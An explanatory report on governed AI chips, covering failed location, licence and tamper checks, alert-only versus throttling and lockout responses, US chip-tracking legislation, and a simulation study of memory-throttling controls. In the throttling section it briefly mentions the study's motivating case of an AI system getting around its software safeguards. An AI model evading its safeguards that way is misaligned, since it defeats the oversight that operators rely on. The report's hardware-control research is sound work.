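# How a Governed AI Chip Should Respond When a Check Fails or Authorisation Is Missing

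## What does a governed AI chip check, and how can a check fail?

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The largest developers link a hundred thousand or more of these chips into a single cluster. A governed AI chip is an accelerator with built-in checks on its authorisation, location, use or physical integrity. Several of its components are already in chips on sale, but the complete chip exists only in designs and proposals. The chip's response mode is what it does when a check fails or cannot be completed. Response modes range from sending a report to destroying the chip's own cryptographic keys.

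Governments want such chips mainly because export law applies at the point of sale. The United States restricts which countries may buy advanced accelerators, but a lawful buyer in a third country can resell a chip or move it across a border, after which the law is hard to enforce. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues for building part of the rule into the chip itself, because sweeping export controls hurt American chip firms and alienate partner countries. A chip that does not work for an unauthorised owner would let governments restrict particular users instead. The same hardware could later help states verify an agreement on large training runs.

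Legislators have so far asked for less. The Chip Security Act, which the US House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed, would have the Commerce Department put location verification on advanced chips and require makers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

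### The parts a check depends on

Nearly every check relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

The root of trust is the hardware that all the other checks depend on. In the H100, it consists of keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, according to a RAND study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). When the chip starts, secure boot verifies the maker's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. This step matters because many of the proposed checks would be part of the firmware, and an owner who could load a different version could leave them out.

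Attestation gives someone else evidence about the chip. The chip measures something about itself, such as which firmware it is running, signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves the device, and sends the result to a verifier who holds the public key. The verifier then knows which chip signed the measurement, but the measurement could still be wrong. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a sound signing module will put a valid signature on a corrupted measurement.

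A licence is a signed, limited permission to compute, which an authoriser (the chipmaker, a regulator or a group of states) issues and the chip verifies. CNAS sketches an architecture that puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module checks that the firmware is valid and current and, where the rules require a licence, that the licence is valid and current too. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

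These checks borrow from existing security engineering, which usually protects a chip's owner from outsiders, but the owner of a governed chip may be the attacker, with physical access to it and unlimited time. The H100's protections were designed to let several customers share a cloud safely, and according to Ansari they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

### Licence, meter and throttling action

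In a January 2024 working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, divided a licensing scheme into three components, which O'Gara and colleagues restate. The licence sets how much computing the chip may do, the meter counts how much it has done, and the throttling action takes effect when no valid licence remains.

Forging or copying a licence has to be hard. The chip therefore keeps the authoriser's public key in memory that the owner cannot alter, and uses it to reject counterfeits. Each licence names the one device it is for, which stops an owner from spreading it over a whole cluster, and carries a serial number that rises with every renewal, so that the chip can refuse one it has already used. (An export licence is a different thing altogether, a legal document that the chip never reads.)

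The meter could measure many things, such as hours of running time, energy drawn, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to memory. James Petrie, whose design O'Gara and colleagues draw on, prefers clock cycles because they are fairly easy to count and track the amount of computing reasonably well. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second completes about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles in thirty days, so a one-month licence could permit that many.

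Whether a licence is metered by cycles or by calendar date matters to honest owners. If a chip spends three weeks in a repair shop, a licence metered by cycles is unaffected, but one with a calendar date loses three weeks. However, an owner can stockpile permissions that have no expiry date and use them all at once, and O'Gara and colleagues give this as their reason for adding a real-time clock. Either way, the count must survive a power cut, and users must not be able to alter it. The performance counters on today's accelerators don't meet the second requirement because users can reset them.

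In this scheme, a "throttling action" can restrict a single capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them, and it can slow the chip or stop it. Ansari reports that in RAND's version, a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its computing performance. Intel On Demand is a similar commercial scheme, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions already present in a processor they own.

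*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can verify its licence offline, and the owner can renew the licence periodically over a connection or by physical delivery. Checks that involve another party fail more easily, and the main example is the location check. In the usual proposal, servers at known sites send the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and each server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds means that the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres.

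### One chip, four kinds of failure

Suppose a cloud company runs an AI chip in a data centre 80 kilometres from a border that export rules forbid the chip to cross. The chip's enclosure has tamper sensors, the chip runs on monthly licences, and timing servers verify its location every day. Four events could trigger a response, and each could result from a violation or have an innocent cause.

One trigger is positive evidence of tampering. Sensors can monitor electrical properties of the chip's enclosure, such as capacitance and resistance, which change if somebody cuts or opens it. The company might have opened it to extract the chip's private key, which would let a device elsewhere answer location challenges as if it were this chip. But a technician might have opened it to replace a failed part, or the sensor might have given a false reading. O'Gara and colleagues treat false alerts from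 such enclosures as a practical obstacle, because even a small rate per chip adds up across a cluster of thousands. They also want sealed groups of chips to detect any unauthorised addition, but ask how an operator would replace broken hardware in one. This suggests that ordinary repairs and tampering could look much the same.

A used-up or expired licence is a much clearer signal. The chip can be quite certain that its allowance is at zero, but it cannot tell why no new one has come. The authoriser may have withheld the renewal because the company bought the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a verification that the law required. It is just as possible that the company filed its paperwork late, its engineers used more cycles that month than they had forecast, or the authoriser's system was down on the day.

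The third trigger is a check that returns a bad result, such as timing measurements that place the chip in the forbidden country. The company may have secretly moved the chip there, or the estimate may be wrong. A 300-kilometre circle around a nearby server covers both sides of this border, so determining which side the chip is on depends on combining measurements from several servers and converting delay into a tighter distance estimate than the speed of light alone allows. Those conversions vary with routing and congestion, and a badly calibrated one could shift the estimate by 80 kilometres even if the chip hasn't moved. A firmware check can also return a bad result. An unrecognised version may mean that the owner has altered the firmware, or only that an update went wrong.

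The last kind of failure is a check that returns no answer. The company could have cut the chip's connection to hide a move, but a damaged cable or an attack that floods the timing servers with traffic would have the same effect, through no fault of any chip owner. Some developers also keep their most sensitive clusters off outside networks to protect them from theft, and O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with that practice among the open questions. A missing reply gives no information about where the chip is, and a very slow one gives hardly any, because either a distant chip or a congested line could cause the delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst whenever the measurements fail to rule out a restricted location. That is a policy choice, and it makes the user bear the consequences of a bad network. A chip that stops when a check is inconclusive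 is fail-closed, and one that keeps running is fail-open.

Stronger cryptography would not show whether these events resulted from wrongdoing or had an innocent cause. A signature can prove that the enclosure sensor tripped or that the allowance ran out, but the reason has to be found outside the chip, in a repair log or at a government office. A response therefore has to be acceptable in both cases, or wait until someone can find out which one applies.

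### Five responses, and how close they are to existing

In an alert-only response, the chip or its operator reports the failure, and the chip keeps running at full speed. Throttling, in the narrower sense, reduces the chip's performance without stopping it. An interconnect cap limits how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, so it remains useful alone but is less effective in a large cluster. A lockout stops the chip from computing until it receives a valid licence. Key erasure, or zeroization, destroys the secret keys stored in the device, usually after a sensor detects tampering.

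Responses can be compared by whether anyone can undo them and whether they need someone outside the chip to act. A mistake does more harm when nobody can undo the response. A response that needs outside action may fail because an owner who controls the network can keep outsiders away.

A third consideration is whether the response exists yet. Ansari reviewed the literature up to 2026 and graded 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. "Currently deployable" mechanisms (levels 7 to 9) have a functional prototype or production system. "Near-term" mechanisms (4 to 6) still need engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" (2 to 3) covers technically plausible ideas with no working prototype, and "speculative" (1) covers concepts without a clear route to implementation. Ansari's categories do not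 exactly match the five responses, so the last column below gives the nearest match.

| Response | Can anyone undo it? | Does it need someone outside the chip? | Nearest mechanism in Ansari's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Nothing to undo on the chip | Yes, to read the alert and act on it | Remote attestation: near-term on commercial hardware, requires R&D against strong attackers |
| Throttling | Yes | Not to begin; a new licence ends it | Remote performance degradation: requires R&D |
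| Interconnect cap | Yes, if the cap is adjustable | Not to apply a stored cap; yes to change it | Networking limits: speculative on the chip, near-term in outside infrastructure |
| Lockout | Yes | Not to begin; a new licence ends it | Hardware off-switch and hardware-enforced licensing: requires R&D |
| Key erasure | Not from anything left on the chip | No | Tamper-triggered wiping, within a larger sealed-enclosure design: requires R&D |

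The only enforcement mechanisms Ansari rates as deployable today are administrative, such as a cloud provider closing a customer's account or a government refusing an export. None of them changes how a chip behaves after delivery. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a chip-design paper from July, likewise reports that enforcement still consists mostly of policy proposals, and offers a throttling mechanism to help fill the gap.

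These grades come from one author's reading of published work, using the more cautious figure where sources disagreed, and assume AI accelerators in possibly hostile hands. Some responses look closer to ready under easier conditions. Commercial hardware security modules, the small sealed computers that banks and others use to guard keys, can already erase those keys, but an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and is much harder to seal. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a minimal offline licence for lockout that a firmware update could deliver to existing chips, possibly within a year, if those chips have certain fairly common security features. CNAS also expects early versions to arrive through firmware, but estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that can withstand a determined owner.

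That second estimate seems the better guide for chips held by people who want to defeat the check, but it covers only development. Ansari cites a further four years before enough such chips are in use. Accelerators sold in the meantime without attestation will keep running alongside them.

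## What does a chip that only raises an alert achieve?

Once an alert-only chip has reported a failed check, any response is up to people. Location verification is the best example because US lawmakers and Nvidia have taken it further than any other check, and because under the main US bill a failed check would lead to a report but no change to the chip.

### How a chip proves where it is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a challenge from a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known site. The challenge is a new random number each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

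Internet traffic mostly runs through glass fibre, where light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the distance limit is tighter than the speed of light in a vacuum implies. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, rather than the 1,500 that the vacuum speed would give. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delay and the chip takes time to sign. The server cannot distinguish these delays from distance, so each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

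For the data centre 80 kilometres from a forbidden border, even a server in the same building would need a reply within 0.8 milliseconds to show that the chip had not crossed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of that name against its critics, gives the method's precision as about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That is barely enough to settle this case, but ample for telling Malaysia from China.

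Extra delay can only make a chip look further away than it is. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that a prompt reply lets officials rule out the possibility that the chip is further away than its intended buyer. The reply does not give them the chip's exact position.

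An owner cannot use proxies or artificial delays to make a distant chip look close, because both add time to the chip's response. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that one of critics' main objections is that owners could fool the check with these methods. They could still shift a position that a verifier estimates from several delays at once, or make a compliant chip look suspicious.

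The risk that an owner extracts the chip's key is more serious. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Wayne Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a key. Their early version re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

Only a fast reply proves anything, so the check works best for an owner who wants to pass it. CNAS (2025) recommended the feature as a way for the owner of a controlled chip to prove that the chip is not in China. In principle, the check could also expose a diverted chip. If a chip whose paperwork places it in Malaysia answered a server in Seoul within 2 milliseconds, it would have to be within 200 kilometres of Seoul. But a smuggler has no reason to let the chip answer, so a failed check will usually mean that proof is missing, and only rarely that the chip is somewhere it should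 not be.

The method is cheap by industry standards. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for a firmware update that allows rapid checks, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. Transformer reports that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers from Google's cloud. Alphabet may already use something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to two unnamed sources in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

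In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a comparison of verification methods at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. According to the summary on CSET's export controls page, they judged timed replies ("pings") and physical inspections the best methods, and found pings more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections. Inspectors would find out why a chip had not replied, which a missing ping cannot show.

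### From a failed check to a penalty

If the cloud company's chip missed its daily check, companies would hear of it before any government did. Under the Chip Security Act, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes it, location data goes to companies, with no live feed to any agency, and a company notifies the authorities only when it has credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is sensible for most failures, such as a damaged cable that the owner can find and replace. But if the owner has secretly sold the chip, an alert sent only to the owner reaches the suspect, and nothing further happens unless the chipmaker receives it too.

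The chipmaker then has to decide what counts as credible evidence. One missed reply surely isn't enough, and a thousand chips that stop replying in the same week probably are, but many cases will lie in between. The chipmaker also has a commercial interest in the decision because, as the Action Fund argues, it profits from every chip it sells, wherever the chip ends up. In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed smuggling as "a nonfactor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. A company that holds this view may require strong evidence before it reports anything.

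If the chipmaker does report, the case reaches the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSIS finds that BIS lacks the scale, tools and reach to follow chips through global supply chains, and recommends more investigators, including some posted to the countries through which chips are diverted. BIS's work is also growing. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed an export licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule. A missed check in any of those countries might now mean a breach, which BIS has to investigate.

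After an alert, someone must still investigate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests pings as a first line of detection, with a video or on-site inspection when something seems wrong. A video tour costs less than a visit, but an owner can stage one or fake the footage with AI. A visit is harder to fake if the owner does not know when it will happen. Inspectors abroad also depend on help from another government, and either government may cooperate poorly. Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair* notes that Singapore says it received only limited assistance from US authorities in its investigation of AI server and chip sales.

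Prosecutors win some of these cases. The Vanguard USA mentions a New York broker who pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion case over diverted Nvidia servers, and nine people whom Taiwan indicted in August 2026 over illegal exports of the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. But Grunewald describes a typical smuggling operation in which a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. An investigator who traces a missed check back to it will find nobody to fine, and American inspectors cannot seize the chips in China.

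Even quite detailed information may lead to little action, as a case from October 2026 shows. The security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. The pages gave each chip's exact model and unique identifier, which is more than many alerts would contain. Lava cautioned that the operators could have routed traffic through China from hardware elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish any breach of export law. Nobody has said publicly where the chips are or how they got onto those networks. A fast signed reply from the chips to a server outside China could have cleared the operators, but nobody had the power to demand one.

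### The case for stopping at an alert

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents it as an advantage that location software could not slow the chip or turn it off. The software would run separately from the computation, much as temperature monitoring does, so a chip that had moved to another country would keep processing as before. The fund makes this point mainly to reassure people who fear a kill switch, but the separation also determines how much harm a mistake can do.

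If network congestion makes a check fail on a chip that only raises an alert, an engineer reads a log or an auditor asks for a video tour while a training run across thousands of chips continues. If the chip locked itself instead, the same congestion would interrupt the run. An alert-only design can therefore tolerate a far higher rate of failed checks on honest users than a lockout can. It also limits the damage from a break-in. CSIS relays a warning that any feature that makes a chip "call home" gives hackers another way in, and this applies to alerts too. But intruders who took over the location servers could not use them to shut down the chips, because the chips would have no shutdown function.

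The other argument for an alert is that it would give enforcers information they lack. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the initial export. The article cites a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Regular checks would probably have drawn attention to the deal while it was under way, because the chips in the early shipments would never have responded from India. An alert would not have stopped those chips from running in Russia, but it could have allowed enforcers to stop the later shipments.

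Supporters also hope that foreign customers will accept a chip that only reports, but the evidence is mixed. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CSIS warns that tracking alone could push buyers towards suppliers with no ties to Washington. The firmer reason to limit a chip to alerts is that an error does little harm, because this follows from the design and does not depend on what foreign governments believe.

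### What an alert leaves undone

An alert alone doesn't stop a diverted chip from computing. Grunewald says that smugglers' shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. If an inquiry into a 10,000-chip shipment took six months, the chips could complete about 44 million chip-hours before it ended, and no later fine would undo the training of a model in that time. The delay matters less when a smuggler is still buying, because investigators can cut off further supply, and most when a single large shipment is enough for the buyer's purpose.

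The other difficulty is that chips can be silent for innocent reasons. Besides isolated clusters, CSIS notes that many data centres sit behind firewalls and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. IAPS adds that pings reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. Yet Transformer reports that investigations have found smuggling typically occurs in transit, on established trade routes. The method is therefore weakest at the stage where most diversion seems to happen. It can confirm that a chip has arrived, but it can't easily distinguish a chip that will never arrive from one that hasn't been unpacked yet.

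Better records would narrow this gap. CNAS proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS would then know which chips should be responding and whom to ask when one does not. It would notice if a chip had not responded for months after its recorded delivery, and the registered owner would have to produce the chip or explain where it went. The alert would still not prove diversion. An alert-only scheme seems to need such records to work at all, and keeping them is more a matter of paperwork than of chip design.

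Even a perfect location check would miss one kind of violation, because it does not show who is using the chip. CSIS relays critics' example of a chip in Singapore that might serve either an American university or a Chinese military contractor. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 export rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. A chip in such a data centre could pass every location check while its operator broke the rule.

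Evidence from the models themselves has a similar gap. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, found statistical traces in the weights of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the method does not show where the chips were or how the developers got access to them, and renting such chips abroad did not appear to be illegal. An investigator would have to combine this evidence with location data and customer records to make a case.

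### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own scheme

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, that draft required location verification within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study stronger mechanisms, such as tamper protection and throttling, and could make them mandatory within two years.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is less specific about the method. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the text, points out that the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and it includes periodic on-site audits. Commerce could choose audits instead of pings, so an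 exporter could comply with the Act without any chip ever answering a challenge. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who can predict an inspection can move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. She notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at random or at very short notice.

The Action Fund quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause restricts what the government can demand under this Act, but it would not stop a chipmaker from adding a lock voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in a later law, so it is narrower than the explicit ban the fund calls it. The clause also comes from an earlier draft than the committee's, although in November 2026 the Argentine news site Infobae, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*,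 still described the Act as a way to locate diverted chips and not to disable them.

By early December the Act was close to becoming law. Its sponsors had attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version already contained it. Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* then reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, had agreed to keep it in the final package. Her sources said the Act had changed very little. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text of the defence bill and Congress had not voted on it, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

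The chip industry had resisted for most of that time. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, recalled Nvidia's own staff reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

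Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster's position more than the association's. In December 2025, Nvidia released its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, as optional software for monitoring the health and inventory of a customer's chips. While the location feature was in development, TRT World reported that it used the chips' security functions and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate the chips' location. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could identify the country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

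On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would make the tool compulsory for some AI-focused cloud companies, known as neoclouds, outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software will verify which chips these companies hold, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips have stayed in their authorised locations. This is close to the mix of pings and inspections that CSET recommended two months earlier.

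The scheme is still modest in scale. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one of the largest AI clusters contains. It also applies only to companies that deal openly with Nvidia, and a distributor that resells chips in transit would never install it. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a customer who ignores it. The company could presumably refuse further sales, which would hurt a growing cloud business badly but would barely affect a shell company.

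Foster wants to go further. According to Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. He had already told reporters in May 2025 that chips without proper authorisation should not boot. A missing licence would then stop the chip without a report from the chipmaker or a visit from an inspector. Tom's Hardware judged this significantly harder to build than a location check, and Foster said he would discuss how to do it with chipmakers.

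## How can a chip be slowed instead of stopped?

Foster's bill would stop an unlicensed chip altogether. Under RAND's licensing scheme, a chip with an expired licence keeps running, but Ansari puts its performance at 1% of normal. O'Gara and colleagues, who include RAND's Gabriel Kulp, give no number, writing only that the chip would "shut down or operate only at a reduced capacity", so the 1% looks more like an example of a very deep cut than a specification.

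A chip slowed to 1% of its normal speed does in a day what it would otherwise do in about 14 minutes. For a customer with work to finish, that is hardly better than the blocked chip in CNAS's design. But because the slowed chip is still on, it can accept a new licence, answer a location check or run a diagnostic, and its owner can save the data in its memory. Copying out the 80 gigabytes that an H100 holds takes a little over a second on a link that carries 60 gigabytes a second, and a little over two minutes at 1% of that rate.

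A designer also has to choose which resource to limit, because limits on different resources would affect different work. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce RAND's list of resources that a chip could count. Limiting the floating-point units, which do arithmetic on fractional numbers, would mainly affect high-accuracy matrix multiplication. Limiting the link to the host computer would affect loading training data and saving a half-trained model.

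According to Ansari, RAND notes that the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power, and that a chipmaker could add logic to cap each count at a value set by the licence. This method is the cheapest because the counters already exist, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, who could reach the counters through the firmware. O'Gara and colleagues add that researchers still need to find out how owners could bypass throttling on current chips.

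### Four controls on a chip's memory

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Haiyue Ma and three colleagues at Princeton University designed four throttling controls and tested them in simulation. They were worried about an AI system that gets around its software safeguards. They argue that when nobody can tell whether such a system is dangerous, slowing it by degrees makes more sense than choosing between full speed and shutdown. The controls would also work for other purposes, such as slowing a smuggled chip whose licence has expired. They need only a trustworthy signal, such as a signed command from an authority, and a licence meter on the chip could presumably send one.

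All four controls act on memory, because a processor can only multiply numbers that have reached it. In a chip such as Nvidia's A100, an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) sit in main memory, which is large but slow. They reach the processor cores through the second-level cache, a smaller and faster store that serves all the cores. Each core also has a shared memory, a still smaller working area for the threads that run on that core.

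The cache-size control reduces the number of places where the cache can put new data. The simulated cache sorts addresses into sets with 16 slots each, and the control's strongest setting leaves only two slots in each set open to new data. The latency control holds each request in a buffer for a chosen number of cycles before the cache handles it. The bandwidth control limits how often the cache can reply. A counter issues one credit every few cycles, and each reply uses up a credit. The port control acts on the shared memory's 32 banks, which can normally all serve a request in the same cycle. It makes groups of banks take turns, and at its strongest setting only four requests get through per cycle.

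Ma and colleagues chose these designs partly because chipmakers already know how to build similar ones. Some Intel processors, for example, can reserve cache slots for important programs. The researchers also tried removing whole sets instead of slots from the cache, but dropped this because removing more sets did not always make the chip slower. An authoriser would presumably want a control whose effect it can predict.

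They measured the effects with Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a graphics processor cycle by cycle, using settings that imitate an A100. They ran matrix multiplications typical of three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They tested the two phases of a model's work separately. In prompt processing (prefill), the model reads all of a prompt's tokens, which are words and fragments of words, together. In token generation (decode), it writes its reply one token at a time.

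The table gives how much each control reduced speed at its one-eighth setting, which for latency means eight times the normal delay. It also gives how long prompt processing took to settle at its new speed and how many flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) each control would add to the chip.

| Control | Loss in prompt processing | Loss in token generation | Settling time | Added flip-flops |
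|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles | 5,120 |
| Cache latency | 3% | 80% | No figure | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles | None |

Cache size and cache latency have opposite effects because the two phases reuse data to different degrees. In the prompt-processing test, the chip handled 4,096 tokens together, so it used every weight 4,096 times. Many cores need the same data, which the cache normally keeps close to them. With most of the cache unavailable, the chip has to discard data and fetch it again from main memory. Extra cache latency slows this phase only slightly, because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait.

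In the generation test, the chip produced one token for each of 128 requests at a time, so it used each weight only 128 times. The cores soon run out of other work and wait for more data, and the added delay lengthens every wait. A smaller cache makes almost no difference because this phase keeps so little data there. Ma and colleagues also varied the number of tokens between these two extremes. Latency was the effective control below roughly 512 to 1,024 tokens, and the other three were effective above that range.

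An authoriser would therefore need at least two of the controls. If it used only the cache-size control, an operator could use the affected chips only for token generation and lose just 3%. Even a job that normally spends equal time on each phase would take only about three times as long. Adding the latency control would raise that to about five times, if the two controls don't interfere with each other.

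### Could these controls reach 1%?

All four controls together would probably not reach RAND's 1%. If they acted independently, their effects would multiply, leaving prompt processing at 0.20 × 0.97 × 0.34 × 0.37, or about 2% of normal speed, and token generation at 0.97 × 0.20 × 0.81 × 0.83, or about 13%.

The true figures are probably higher, because Ma and colleagues found that the effects of most pairs of controls overlap. Once one shortage is slowing the chip, a second adds less delay. They also found a few pairs that reinforced each other, including a smaller cache combined with slower main memory, because a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory.

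Slowing the chip's clocks would be a blunter method. In the simulation, running the chip's internal network clock at one-eighth speed cut prompt processing by 87% and token generation by 59%. Graphics processors already adjust their clocks to save power, so much of the required mechanism exists. The researchers set this method aside because it slows every kind of program, but an authoriser may want that when a licence has expired.

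### Side effects, speed and cost

Keeping other programs fast matters more when a chip does several kinds of work, as it might at a university. Ma and colleagues tested their controls on six non-AI programs from CUDA Samples, Nvidia's collection of example code. The programs covered scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language-model calculations. The port control mostly avoided slowing them too, except for FDTD3d, a scientific program that also depends on shared memory. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything.

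This is encouraging, but six example programs at their default settings are weak evidence, because they may put much less pressure on the cache than a real research program would. The controls also respond to how a program uses memory, whatever its purpose. An engineering simulation built on large matrix multiplications would use memory much as prompt processing does, and would probably slow down about as much.

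Another advantage of the port control is that it can slow some cores while the rest run normally, with full use of the cache and main memory. A cloud company might use this to slow one customer on a chip without affecting another.

All four controls change setting within a clock cycle or on the next request. The cache-size control then takes longest to have its full effect, about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed slots stays usable until newer data replaces it. The paper mistakenly converts this to about 50 milliseconds. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, nearly 900 times less. Either delay is negligible for a licence that lasts a month. The latency control has no settling time because the slowdown in token generation isn't steady. The chip seems to work at nearly its usual rate for most of a calculation, and then the last few instructions take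 very long to finish.

The extra circuitry is also negligible. The cache-size control needs one bit for each of 16 slots at each of eight settings in each of the cache's 40 banks, or 5,120 bits in total. Most of the latency control's circuitry is a 256-bit buffer in each bank that holds the waiting request. A flip-flop stores one bit and takes a few dozen transistors, so even the latency control would need well under a million transistors, compared with the 80 billion in an H100. Fitting the controls into a commercial design and protecting them from the chip's owner would be harder.

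### Where the evidence stops

These results come from simulation. Ma and colleagues used a real A100 only to measure how the calculations use the chip's resources, and they did not build the controls into any hardware. The A100 is several generations old, but Ma and colleagues expect the same trends on newer chips, which have the same kinds of memory. They accept that the exact figures and the ranking of the controls may change. For whole models, they added up the simulated times for the main calculations, leaving out smaller operations and the gaps between calculations, and found the same pattern as in the individual tests.

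The study also covers only inference, the use of a finished model, whereas many proposals for governed chips concern training. Training handles large batches of data, so it probably resembles prompt processing and would respond to the cache-size control. But the simulations did not include training's backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, or its constant exchange of data with other chips.

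The security assumptions may matter more. Ma and colleagues assume that no software can reach the controls and that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access. This is reasonable when the threat is an AI system that can act only through software, but it is a much stronger assumption when the threat is an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

They also argue that rewriting software could not recover much of the lost speed, because the programs in their tests already adapt to the resources available. This is plausible, since the scarce resource still limits whatever runs on the chip. However, they did not test programs written specifically for a throttled chip.

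### How many extra chips would make up for a slowdown?

If each chip runs at a fraction *f* of its full speed, the owner needs 1/*f* times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. Offsetting an 80% cut in speed takes five times as many chips. The last few percentage points matter most, because offsetting a 90% cut takes ten times as many chips and offsetting a 99% cut takes a hundred times as many.

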